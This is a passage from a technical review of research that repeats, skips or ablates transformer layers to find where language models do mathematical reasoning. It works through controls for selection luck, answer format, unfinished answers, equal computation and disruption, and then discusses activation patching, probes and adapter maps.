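Panuganti's search in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the removal experiments point to different layers for maths. Of the ten blocks tested, repeating layers 3 to 5 gave the best overall result, with maths up 5.6% and no errors on the reasoning probe. Nepal and colleagues, who removed layers from the same model, found that maths depended most on layer 23. When Panuganti repeated layers 23 to 25, the reasoning score stayed perfect but the maths score fell by 33.1%. These layers may perform a calculation that the model must do only once, such as adding the carry. Or maths may be easier to disrupt than the reasoning probe, which the intact model already answered perfectly. The repetition results are consistent with both explanations.

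### Repetition in smaller steps

Chen and colleagues changed the repetition itself so that the stream stays closer to what the later layers expect. Let $g(x)$ be the block's output for input $x$, and $F(x) = g(x) - x$ the change it makes. A normal pass gives $x + F(x)$. This has the same form as one step of Euler's method for the differential equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x),$$

which describes a state that changes continuously. Euler's method approximates the solution by moving in a straight line for a short time, here from $t=0$ to $t=1$. An ordinary second pass continues to $t=2$, but the later layers learned to work with states from $t=1$. Chen and colleagues therefore take $K$ smaller steps that together still end at $t=1$:

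$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(g(x_k) - x_k\bigr).$$

They call this a damped update. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 2, and the block adds half of its input. One pass gives 3, and an ordinary second pass gives 4.5. Two damped steps go from 2 to 2.5 and then to 3.125, which is much closer to the 3 that later layers normally receive.

When Chen and colleagues used four passes of ordinary repetition in Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, average accuracy fell by 10.2 points and perplexity on LAMBADA rose from about 13 to 1,054. Their paper is inconsistent about two ordinary passes, the case closest to Ng's. It lists a gain of 0.51 points in one place but describes a steady decline with every added pass in another.

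Damped repetition gave small gains when the block was short. In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two steps through layers 12 to 15 raised average accuracy on 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Repeating a block of six layers lowered it by 0.82 points, a block of twelve by 0.63, and the whole model by 27.7. If the form explanation is right, long blocks should do worse, because the stream can change over more layers.

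The differential equation is less convincing as an explanation of the gains. Its exact solution in the example above is about 3.3 at $t=1$, and smaller steps bring the state closer to this value. But the later layers were trained on the result of one large step, which is 3, so a more accurate solution isn't obviously better for them. The midpoint, Heun and fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods are more accurate because they estimate the change at several points in each step, yet they scored 0.65–0.92 points below the damped update and slightly below the intact model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the block does not behave like a smooth differential equation. The damped update may help simply because it adds computation without moving the state far from its usual range.

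The tasks that improved also cast doubt on the claim that repetition locates reasoning. The largest and most reliable gains were on multiple-choice tests that require a lot of knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, gained 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on the science test GPQA. Within MMLU, the subjects with the largest gains often involved calculation. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 5.9 points on college physics and 5.6 on high-school maths, although its average over all 57 subjects fell by 0.1. But these are the best subjects out of many, and the physics gain was only six questions out of 102.

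Chen and colleagues do agree with Ng that the best block is near the middle of the model. In their models above 1.7 billion parameters, the centre of the best block was 43–71% of the way through. The centre of Ng's block is at about 60%, and the centre of the best block in Qwen3-8B is at about 56%. Both readings predict this agreement. The middle layers may do the reasoning, and Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that in Llama 2 those layers also share one way of representing information.

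### Models that training prepares for repetition

One way to separate the two readings is to compare models that have the same architecture but were not equally prepared to process their own output. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) does this with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It compares ordinary models, trained at full depth from the start, with "grown" models, which started with few layers and repeatedly had copies of their middle layers inserted during training. After each insertion, the copies could develop separately. The finished grown models had as many layers and weights as the ordinary ones, but their neighbouring blocks of four layers shared an origin.

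Kapl and colleagues then repeated a four-layer block in the middle of each model without further training. This raised the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task to as much as twice its original level, while the ordinary models rarely benefited. One repetition brought most of the improvement, and two usually gave the best score. Repeating the block more than twice often lowered the score.

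Growing probably makes a block better at processing its own output, because the next block began as a copy of it. That favours the form explanation, but the grown models were also better at reasoning before any blocks were repeated. At the larger size, the model grown with the better of the two methods scored 48.0% on simple reasoning tasks, including copying words and tracing values through a list of assignments, compared with 34.6% for the ordinary model. A more capable block may also contribute more on a second pass, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form.

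Another experiment shows that we can learn little about a block from a failed repetition. Kapl and colleagues repeated a block during the last 15% of training so that the model could adapt to the repetition. The table gives the larger models' accuracy on GSM8K after training on the same maths-heavy data.

| Block repeated in late training | Ordinary model | Grown model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 13.3% |
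| Layers 8 to 11 | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Layers 12 to 15 | 11.8% | 15.5% |

The ordinary model's gains are small enough to be chance, but the grown model's gain of 4 points from repeating layers 8 to 11 is about three standard errors. Repeating the other block also raised the grown model's score, so a gain from repetition doesn't identify a single place where a model reasons.

*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether a repeated block must contain several layers. The paper's models take a question with a list of possible answers and assign each answer a probability in a single pass. They generate no text, so repeating layers can't raise their scores by fixing the format of a written answer.

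Most of the tests used Von, a 28-layer model with 395 million parameters. Berghaus and colleagues trained it to run layers 9 to 17 between one and four times with the damped update. They then trained versions that split these nine layers into smaller units, each completing all its passes before the next began. The table shows how much accuracy improved from one pass to four on problems that mostly needed longer chains of reasoning than those in training.

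| How layers 9 to 17 repeat | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| As one block of nine | 8.7 |
| As units of four and five layers | 7.9 |
| As three units of three | 5.9 |
| As four units of two and one single layer | 4.0 |
| Each layer separately | 1.5 |

All five versions used the same amount of computation, so too little computation can't explain the weak results from single layers here, though it might in Ng's experiment. Across eight versions with single-layer loops, including some that looped all 28 layers, the gain was only 0.8 to 1.7 points. The size of the update doesn't explain the small gain either. In two of the single-layer versions, the repeated layers moved the stream 3.0 and 6.8 times as far as one normal pass, compared with 1.5 times for the block.

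Berghaus and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When the whole block repeats, its first layer can use the output of its last layer from the previous pass. When each layer repeats separately, the first layer finishes before the last has started. Suppose that in a story, the lamp is left of the chair and the chair is above the box. One pass might combine these two facts, and a second pass through the whole block could combine the result with a third fact.

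This supports Ng's view that several layers work together, but not that they form an indivisible unit. Splitting the nine layers into groups of four and five lowered the score by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Leaving out the first and last layers of the block also made almost no difference, and the gain was 8.6 points. These results come from one small model and from development data that Berghaus and colleagues used while choosing their design.

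Repeating the layers helped only when the model was trained with the loop. On a separate test with chains of up to ten statements, an ordinarily trained Von scored 70.6% with one pass and 70.7% when Berghaus and colleagues repeated layers 9 to 17 only at test time. The version trained with the loop scored 85.7%. An ordinary model with about the same total training computation reached 74.9%, so more training alone didn't close the gap. The gain shows what these layers can learn to do in a loop, but it doesn't show that they did the reasoning in the original model.

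To check what the trained loop works on, Berghaus and colleagues also let each pass update only some of the words in a story and kept the rest as they were before the loop. Updating only the statements needed for the answer worked about as well as updating the whole story, while updating only the irrelevant statements barely helped. The two restricted versions differed by 26 to 32 points, though in a single training run. This is more direct evidence of reasoning in a block than a higher score alone, because it links the extra passes to the facts the model has to combine.

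## Controls for gains from repeating layers

Repeating a block of layers can raise a model's score even if the block has nothing to do with reasoning. The block may have scored best by chance among thousands tested, or the second pass may only help the model format or finish its answers properly. Extra computation might help at any depth, and disturbing the model might help by weakening something that lowers its score. The table lists a control for each explanation.

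| Possible cause of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| The search picked a lucky block | Test the block on new questions |
| More answers have the right format | Use a prompt that already fixes the format |
| More answers are finished | Make both models finish their answers |
| The model with the repeated block had extra training | Train an identical model without the repetition |
| Extra computation helps at any depth | Repeat a block of equal length elsewhere, and give the ordinary model equal computation |
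| The second pass disrupts something harmful | Replace its update with a random vector of the same length |

### The luckiest of 3,240 blocks

Suppose that repeating a block has no effect on ability, and that every altered model guesses on 16 questions with a 50% chance of being right each time. One model then scores 15 or 16 with probability

$$\frac{16 + 1}{2^{16}} = \frac{17}{65{,}536} \approx 0.00026.$$

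Ng compared 3,240 blocks. With that many independent models, the chance that the best one scores 15 or 16 is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{17}{65{,}536}\right)^{3240} \approx 0.57.$$

The best model is almost certain to score at least 14, so a researcher who looked only at that model would see a jump from 50% to 88% or more even though there was no real effect.

Ng's search was less likely than this to produce a high score by luck. Ng gave partial credit for nearly correct numbers, which reduces the chance variation in the scores. If the credit for each question were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of 3,240 models would typically score about 75% instead of 94%. The blocks also overlap, so the altered models tend to get the same questions right. If the models were equivalent to only 300 independent ones, the chance that at least one would get 15 or 16 questions right would fall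 from 57% to about 7.5%. But overlapping blocks also tend to get the same lucky results, so a cluster of good neighbours is not much better evidence than a single good block.

Larger retests address the problem more directly. Ng's search didn't use the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, so a block that was merely lucky should show no gain there on average. Ng's block improved scores on five of the six benchmarks, which luck in the search can't explain. The evidence for the best block in the Qwen3-8B sweep is weaker, because Westerhoff and colleagues picked it from 666 blocks using the same questions that measured its gain, and they report no retest.

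Testing one method on several models also helps control for chance. Chen and colleagues repeated blocks of three and four layers with their damped update in four models. Accuracy rose in all eight cases, by 0.21 to 0.85 points. The gains are small, and the two results for each model are not independent, but eight gains are less likely than one to be due to chance.

### A separate program for every question

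Selection has a much larger effect when researchers choose the layers separately for each question. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) define a "program" as a list of layers to skip, run once or repeat. They searched for programs that gave the right answer to individual problems from DART-Math, a maths dataset with five levels of difficulty.

With its layers in the normal order, Qwen3-8B solved 42.3% of the easiest problems and 8.6% of the hardest. The search found a working program for 92.4% of the easiest problems and 44.2% of the hardest. In all four models tested, combining skips and repeats solved more problems than either did alone. Li and colleagues conclude that the normal order uses only a narrow part of a model's capacity to reason.

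The search checks every program against the correct answer. A usable method would have to pick an order of layers without knowing the answer, so the search results are an upper bound on what it could achieve. The released code tries 100 programs per question. If each had an independent 1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed on $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of the questions.

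Li and colleagues therefore trained a router, a small network that reads the question and predicts a program. On the easiest problems, the router's first choice scored 54.6% in Llama-3.2-3B, while the unaltered model scored 48.9% with randomly sampled answers. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, the unaltered model scored 51.1%, so the router's gain was only 3.5 points, or five of the 141 test questions. On the other four difficulty levels, the router beat greedy decoding by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

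The router also helped a 24-layer Qwen model while running slightly fewer than 24 layers on average, so extra computation can't explain that gain. The router was trained only on maths, but it raised this model's scores on two other sets of arithmetic word problems, from 59.1% to 63.8% and from 41.7% to 46.7%, and on a range of MMLU-Pro subjects.

### Answers in the wrong format

Westerhoff and colleagues audited these results by running the released search on a reconstruction of the same data. They found a problem with the prompt, which required the final answer in a box and gave as an example a box containing the word "ANSWER". The model also had only 50 tokens for its reply. Qwen3-8B often copied the placeholder, and Qwen2.5-3B usually started to reason and ran out of tokens before it wrote a box. The scoring counted both as wrong answers.

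In the audit, Westerhoff and colleagues compared the router with one fixed program, which they chose on separate validation questions and applied to every test question. They also tried a prompt that demonstrated the format with a solved example, 1 + 1. The table gives results for the easiest problems. The changes are in points, and the ranges cover three searches with different random seeds.

| Model | Prompt | Normal order | Router | Fixed program |
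|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 0.9% | +1.1 to +7.4 | +34.3 to +43.0 |
| | With example | 54.2% | −3.9 to −2.1 | −3.7 to −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 42.8% | −6.9 to +1.6 | +6.7 to +9.4 |
| | With example | 65.8% | −15.9 to −1.1 | −4.6 to −1.6 |

The fixed program gained more than the router wherever the router gained, so choosing a program for each question did not help. All the gains came from questions on which the normal layer order gave a placeholder or no boxed answer. Adding the example to the prompt corrected the format better than either method, and the gains then disappeared.

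One of the successful fixed programs for Qwen3-8B repeated layers 15 and 34. Repeating them only helped the model put its answer in a box, so a researcher who read the gain as a sign of reasoning would have wrongly attributed mathematical ability to those two layers.

The audit doesn't explain everything Li and colleagues reported. Llama-3.2-3B and an older Qwen model had no serious format problem, and Westerhoff and colleagues could not reproduce the router's gains on them. The router's gains also varied between searches, from 0.7 to 13.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B on the second-easiest problems, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

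Westerhoff and colleagues then ran their own broader search on six models, using the prompt with the example. They still found many programs that corrected wrong answers, but most of these corrections were brittle. When they took programs with at least two edits (each a skipped or repeated segment) and undid one edit at a time, the correction broke in 45% of cases for Qwen3-32B, 67% for the older Qwen model, and more than half for five of the six models. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers could check only reduced programs that the search had already run, and the search tends to build on programs that work. If repeating a block supplied a missing step of reasoning, the correction would probably not depend so often on a separate edit elsewhere in the model.

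The programs also corrected 64% of wrong answers that were close to the right one in value or form, compared with 41% of unrelated wrong answers. Westerhoff and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs mostly adjust an answer the model has nearly reached.

Gains on multiple-choice tests can similarly come from pushing the model towards a particular letter. Westerhoff and colleagues shuffled the options on MMLU-Pro without changing their content. The layer programs that had corrected Qwen3-8B's answers then did worse than the normal layer order, because they had pushed the model towards the letter that happened to be correct. A router trained on this test kept proposing the same five programs, three of which chose nearly the same letter every time. The normal layer order plus four fixed letters matched the combined success rate of all five programs. Shuffling the options is therefore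 a useful control for any gain on a multiple-choice test.

Varying the layers still helped somewhat on the maths problems. Five programs chosen using other questions gave at least one correct answer to 43% of questions on average, compared with 37% for five sampled answers from the unaltered model. Different programs thus produce a useful variety of answers, though nobody has shown how to tell which answer is right.

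### Unfinished answers

A fixed program also seemed to help Qwen3-32B, even with the example in the prompt. The table shows its results on the second-hardest level.

| Layers | Token limit | Accuracy | No boxed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 50 | 16.6% | 58.6% |
| Fixed program | 50 | 33.4% | 9.2% |
| Normal order | 512 | 57.6% | 16.0% |
| Normal order | 1,024 | 70.6% | 2.6% |

The fixed program doubled accuracy because it made the model answer before it reached the limit. Raising the limit helped much more, but it also gave the model room to reason, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

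A fairer control makes both models finish within the same limit. In *There Is No Free Loop* (October 2026), Sukthanker and Cameron did this with budget forcing, which ends the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit to leave room for the answer. They turned Qwen3.5 base models into reasoning models by training them on worked reasoning. One version repeated a block during and after this training. The other never repeated the block but received the same data in the same order for the same number of steps, so extra training could not explain a difference between them.

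The smallest model has 0.8 billion parameters and 24 layers. Repeating a block raised the number of layer passes per token from 24 to 30. The table gives the model's accuracy in %, averaged over two training runs.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average | GSM8K answers finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 54.7 | 33.0 | 43.9 | 72 |
| Repeated block | 61.2 | 35.1 | 48.2 | 76 |
| Twin, forced to finish | 63.8 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 97 |
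| Repeated block, forced to finish | 68.5 | 44.6 | 56.5 | 97 |
| Twin, forced, three times the training | 68.4 | 51.9 | 60.1 | 97 |
| Repeated block, forced, three times the training | 74.0 | 54.2 | 64.1 | 98 |

Forcing the twin to finish raised its average by about 10 points, more than twice the original gain from repetition. If Sukthanker and Cameron had forced only the twin to finish, repetition would have looked useless. When both models were forced to finish, the one with the repeated block still scored 2.3 points higher, and 4.0 points higher after more training.

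Repetition therefore improves this model's accuracy as well as helping it finish. On GSM8K problems that both versions finished without the rule, the version with the repeated block was right 79.1% of the time and the twin 75.6%. The version with the repeated block also did better in all four training runs of the main comparison, which would have a 1 in 16 chance of happening if the two versions were equally good.

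However, with forced finishing and the standard amount of training, the advantage came entirely from GSM8K, since both versions scored 44.6% on MATH-500. When Sukthanker and Cameron changed the rule to reserve 1,024 tokens for the answer instead of 512, the lead was no longer statistically significant at the standard token limit, although it was at higher limits. They tested the larger reserve with only one training run.

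### Equal computation

The six extra layer passes add about 25% to the computation for each token, and the ordinary twin could use that computation in other ways. Sukthanker and Cameron tested the twin with token limits from half to twice the standard one, then took its best score among the settings that used no more computation than the model with the repeated block. They chose the best setting using the test questions themselves, which favours the twin.

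With forced finishing, the 0.8B model with the repeated block still scored higher, 57.3% to 54.8% over four training runs. After three times as much training, it scored higher by 64.1% to 60.2% over two runs. Longer answers were therefore not a better use of the same computation.

The larger models failed the earlier test, in which each model is compared with a twin that does not repeat layers. After the same short training, the 4B model averaged 82.3% with repetition and 82.7% without it, and the 9B model averaged 85.9% with repetition and 86.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. After longer training, the models were tested on five benchmarks that included harder competition problems and science questions. The 4B model scored 59.7% with or without repetition. The 9B model, in a single training run, scored 66.3% with repetition and 67.6% without it.

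The tests may simply have been too insensitive to detect a benefit, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. On the five benchmarks, the 9B twin scored 7.9 points higher than the 4B twin with about 2.25 times the parameters. The repeated block used in the longer training added 29% to the computation per token. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation, that should be worth about

$$7.9 \times \frac{\ln 1.29}{\ln 2.25} \approx 7.9 \times 0.314 \approx 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

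The 95% interval for the effect of repetition was −1.1 to +1.1 points in the 4B model and −3.1 to +0.5 in the 9B model. Both intervals exclude a gain of that size, but not a smaller one. They also don't account for differences between training runs, which matters most for the 9B model.

Another recipe for the 4B model added loss terms to encourage it to benefit from the second pass. When Sukthanker and Cameron applied it after the model had learned to reason, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 51.0%. It is unknown why only the smallest model benefits from repetition. Having more room to improve can't be the whole reason, since the 4B model solved fewer than half of the competition and science problems and still gained nothing.

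### Moving the repeated block

To test whether the position of the block matters, researchers have to repeat a block of the same length at a different depth, because a twin without any repetition can't show this. Sukthanker and Cameron did this in Qwen3-8B without further training. They shifted the repeated seven-layer block through the 36-layer model two layers at a time, which gave 17 positions with the same amount of computation. Their damped update was similar to that of Chen and colleagues.

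Repeating a block of layers ruined the model when the block started in the first seven layers. It raised average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro when the block started at layers 8 to 16, and made no difference or did harm when the block started deeper. Extra computation therefore helps only at some depths in this model. But the useful blocks together cover layers 8 to 22, so the result points to a broad region rather than a particular circuit. It also fits the explanation that a block can be repeated without harm where the residual stream keeps the same form.

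The size of the second step also mattered. When Sukthanker and Cameron repeated seven of the useful layers without damping, the MATH-500 score fell to 54.0%, from 76.3% for the unaltered model. Repeating the same layers with damping and two extra passes through one MLP improved GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores in all three evaluations but didn't clearly change the MATH-500 score.

Light training gave a model without repeated layers most of the benefit of repeating them. Before training, damped repetition of layers 14 to 20, with an additional MLP repeat, raised GSM8K accuracy from 88.7% to 92.0%. Sukthanker and Cameron then trained this version and a copy without the repeats on 33 million tokens, mainly to imitate the unaltered model. Both improved and ended within one point of each other on all three benchmarks.

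After this training, the position of the block no longer clearly mattered either. Sukthanker and Cameron compared the chosen block with the same block moved earlier or later, a random arrangement of repeats that used the same amount of compute, and the arrangement that Chen and colleagues recommend. On GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, the chosen block was not clearly better than any of them. On BBH and a test of software tool use, it scored higher than every alternative, but only its lead over the random arrangement was statistically significant.

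The best position also differed between model families. The search chose layers 1 to 8 for the 4B Qwen3.5 base model and layers 0 to 7 for the 9B, at the start of the network. Repeating blocks that began at layers 13 to 20 made these models worse at predicting reasoning text. It seems more likely that the search finds layers that can process their own output than that it finds where reasoning happens. If it found where reasoning happens, these two models would reason in their first quarter and Qwen3-8B near its middle. Repeating the early layers also did not make the Qwen3.5 models more accurate.

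For the 0.8B model, the only one that passed both main tests, Sukthanker and Cameron report no results with the block moved or the repeats placed at random, so its gain might come from extra computation at almost any depth.

### A random vector instead of a second pass

Even if repeating a block helps more than repeating its neighbours, it might help by disturbing something. For example, if some component makes the model abandon correct answers, a second pass through the block could weaken that component's effect without adding any reasoning. Deleting layer 28 of Llama similarly seemed to improve its maths, though perhaps only by chance.

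On the easiest problems in the search by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B reached 70.3% when programs could only repeat layers and 67.1% when they could only skip them. The search found almost as many corrections by removing computation as by adding it, so gains from repeating layers may well have a cause other than the extra computation.

Norm-matched noise can test for disruption here too. Let $y$ be the stream after the block's normal pass and $y'$ the stream after repetition. The researcher replaces the second pass's change, $y' - y$, with a random vector of the same length,

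$$y + \lVert y' - y \rVert\, u,$$

where $u$ is again a random direction with length one. With damped repetition, $y'$ is the damped result, so the random vector becomes shorter too.

If adding random vectors raises the score as much as the second pass does, the block's computation is not responsible for the gain. If it doesn't, disruption is a less likely explanation but still possible, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions rarely disturb the few directions that later layers use. A stricter control adds the change that the second pass makes on a *different* question. That change has a realistic direction and could still make the model box its answer or stop earlier, but it contains nothing about the current problem. If the gain disappears with this control, it probably depends on the problem itself.

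Lys and colleagues included random noise of this kind in their study of repetition. Sukthanker and Cameron did not, but they found a clear case in which repetition improved a measure for the wrong reason. Models trained to follow instructions are often overconfident, so merely spreading their probabilities over more tokens lowers perplexity. A search on Qwen3-1.7B found a repetition that lowered perplexity by 17.1%, but dividing the unaltered model's token scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities lowered it by 27.4%.

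Sukthanker and Cameron therefore compared the models at whatever temperature suited each one best. With $L(T)$ for the average loss at temperature $T$, the measure is

$$\exp\Bigl(\min_{T>0} L(T)\Bigr).$$

By this measure, the repetition made predictions 12.2% worse. The model with the repetition also scored lower on MATH-500, with 59.2% accuracy compared with 68.2% for the unaltered model. Adjusting the temperature removes only this one cause of a false gain. Repetitions chosen with the corrected measure still didn't clearly improve accuracy in the 1.7B and 14B models.

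### What a surviving gain says about location

None of these results passes every control. The 0.8B model's gain persists in comparisons with an identically trained twin, with forced finishing and with equal computation, but it was not tested against a moved block or a random vector. In Qwen3-8B, the gain depended on the block's position but largely disappeared after light training.

If a future gain persisted under all of these controls, on new questions and with the prompt format fixed, it would show that a second pass through these layers helps the model with the task in a way that equal computation at other depths doesn't. If scores on a comparison task had room to rise but stayed the same, the benefit would also be specific to reasoning.

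That conclusion would still apply only to the block's second pass. In the unaltered model, the block runs once, on a different input, and may normally prepare information that later layers use for reasoning.

A gain from repeating a block of layers would not rule out reasoning in other layers, because a search for gains misses any layer whose step must happen only once, such as adding the carried 1 in a sum. To find out what the block normally contributes, researchers would have to disturb its first pass and trace which information about the problem is lost.

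## Whether a needed layer is where the reasoning happens

If a layer has passed every control so far, the model needs it for maths in particular. But the layer may still do none of the maths, for example if it only moves a finished result to where the model uses it.

### Four claims about a layer

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to support claims about where reasoning happens in a model, and each kind establishes something different. The table applies each kind to one layer and the problem 47 + 63.

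| Claim | Usual test | What it would mean for 47 + 63 |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable | Train a probe on the residual stream at that depth | A simple classifier can tell from the stream that the sum is 110 |
| The layer is needed | Ablation | Without the layer, the model gets the sum wrong |
| Restoring it is enough | Activation patching | Putting the layer's normal output into a failing run brings back 110 |
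| The computation happens there | Compare what enters the layer with what leaves it | The layer receives 47 and 63 and produces 110 |

A probe is a small, usually linear classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, then the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

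In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. Usually a clean run that gives the right answer is the donor, and a corrupted run that gives a wrong one receives the copy. If $\text{LD}$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

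The patching score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean result. Resample ablation makes the same swap but measures what the model loses, while patching tests whether the answer moves towards the donor's. Researchers often copy the whole residual stream at some depth instead of one layer's output. If this succeeds, it shows that the information is present by that depth, but not which layer put it there.

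A layer can be enough to restore an answer without being needed for it. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score when the right answer is "yes" and −1.5 when it is "no", and the model answers "yes" if the total is above zero. On a "yes" question the total is 2. Removing either component leaves 1, so the answer stays the same. Replacing either one with its output from a "no" question gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer flips. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in general, removal and replacement tests depend on different quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions. Ablation can also fail to show that a component is needed because of self-repair or, among single neurons, because their effects cancel out.

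### A layer that only copies

A hypothetical model reads "47 + 63 =". The vector at "63" is the first that can contain information about both numbers, and by layer 14 it holds the sum, 110. The model produces its answer from the vector at "=", so layer 15 copies 110 there and does nothing else. When the model recalls a fact, a different layer does the copying.

Removing layer 15 ruins the model's maths but spares its recall of facts. We can suppose that a random vector of the same length harms neither, so both contrasts are clearly positive and the layer is load-bearing for maths. In the prompt "47 + 63 =", a probe at the "=" token can read 110 after layer 15 but not before. If researchers insert the layer's output from "20 + 31 =", the model answers 51. The layer passes the tests for readability, need and restoration, yet the model had worked out the sum before layer 15 ran. A probe at the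 "63" token would reveal this, but researchers who look only at the last token would miss it.

It seems fair to count moving a result to where the model uses it as part of reasoning, especially for problems with several steps. But the claim should then be that layer 15 moves the sum, not that it calculates it.

Some layers in Llama-3-8B behave rather like this, except that they move the numbers before the calculation instead of the result after it. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied short problems such as 42 + 20 − 15, which the model answers with a single token. They replaced each token's vector after the first 15 layers with its average over other problems that had the same token in that position. Each number's vector then contained information about that number but not about the others. They let the last token receive information from the other tokens only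 in layers 15 and 16. On sums of three numbers, the modified model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the intact model got right. The correct answer became readable at the last token only around layer 24, so most of the calculation probably happens after the transfer.

The transfer is also necessary. When Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the other tokens in layer 15 of the otherwise intact model, accuracy fell sharply on every arithmetic task they tested. Three attention heads in layers 15 and 16 each attended mainly to one of the three numbers.

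The stripped-down version worked just as well on these sums in Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 15 of that model is one of the layers Nepal and colleagues found critical for maths, so part of its role may be to fetch numbers from other tokens. This would fit the sample answer in which Llama had a sound plan but got its divisions wrong. It is probably not the whole explanation, because removing only the layer's MLP also reduced maths accuracy, and an MLP can't move information between tokens. Even on one-step word problems, the stripped-down model solved at most 2%, so ordinary language requires other transfers or earlier processing.

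Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, raise the same problem for activation patching in general, where a component can look important because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. They therefore copy weights instead of activations, moving one component's weights from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, and measure how far the base model's internal state shifts towards the trained model's. The likely sources of the signal were in shallow layers, while components in the middle layers gathered and routed it. A similar swap between a base model and a maths-trained version would show where the training changed the model, but not where the base model's existing ability is located.

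### Three maps of one kind of failure

Different measures can point to different layers even for a single kind of failure. Labiosa and colleagues studied maths problems that a model normally solves but fails when the text contains typos, scanning errors or similar corruption. They made three maps of each model's layers. The sensitivity map shows how far the corruption moves the internal state, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted states. The causality map shows the share of failed problems that the model solves when the clean state is restored at one layer. The repair map shows how much adding a small trained adapter to a group of about five layers changes accuracy on corrupted problems.

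Two checks show whether the patching works. The identity patch, which restores the clean state at every layer, should recover nearly all the lost answers, and inserting random noise should recover few. Labiosa and colleagues trusted a causality map only if the identity patch recovered at least 80%. Phi-3.5-mini reached 100% on 50 problems and Llama-3-8B reached 90% on 100, while Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B reached 67% at most. Qwen2.5-14B passed with 85.0%, but random noise recovered 20.5% of its failures. Restoring its last layer recovered only 26.2%, so most of that recovery may not depend on the clean state.

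In the two smaller models that passed, sensitivity and causality were negatively correlated across layers, with rank correlations of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3. Restoring the clean state helped most where corruption had changed the state least. But neighbouring layers give similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. Even five independent layers in perfectly reversed order would give a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or about 0.017, so the reported p-values below 0.001 look too low. The Phi-3.5 result is also hard to reconcile with the description of its sensitivity map, which says that corruption changes the early layers most, because patching worked best in layers 1 to 8. Both findings are compatible with the negative correlation only if sensitivity falls very quickly and then slowly rises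 again.

Patching favours early layers because a clean state at layer 1 gives every later layer clean input too, wherever the model does the maths. In Llama-3, restoring the state worked best at layer 1. This probably shows where the model reads misspelt words, and is weak evidence of where it solves the problem. In Phi-3.5, the internal states for failed and solved problems differed most at layers 28 to 32, far from the layers where patching worked best.

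The table shows how adapters in different layers changed accuracy on corrupted GSM8K problems, in points. For Qwen, the fourth column refers to layers 8 to 11.

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Layers 10–14 | Layers 15–19 | Deepest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 | −3.4 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | – | −2.7 | +1.1 |

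Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers their diagnostics flag are the worst places for an adapter, but the table supports a weaker claim, that adapters did little or no good in any layer and were least harmful in the deepest layers, where patching helped least. In Phi-3.5, however, adapters were only mildly harmful in the layers where patching worked best, and most harmful in the group just after them. The two methods also differ in that patching inserts the exact clean state for one problem, while an adapter has to learn a single correction for every problem, including those without typos.

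The repair map originally had a false peak at layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, because the scoring used a 100-token limit that cut off many solutions. Raising the limit to 512 tokens changed the result for the adapter in those layers, mentioned earlier, from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 3.5. A Qwen adapter also went from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5.

### Readable in one layer, fragile in another

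Many researchers combine probes with ablation. They find the direction from which a probe reads a variable, remove it from the stream, and treat the loss of accuracy as a measure of how much the model needed the variable. If $w$ is the probe's direction, with length one, the altered stream is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

*Refit the Probe* trains a new probe on the altered vectors to test whether the alteration removed the variable. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the new probe was 100% accurate, like the old one. In a small Mamba model that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the alteration and 98.8% after.

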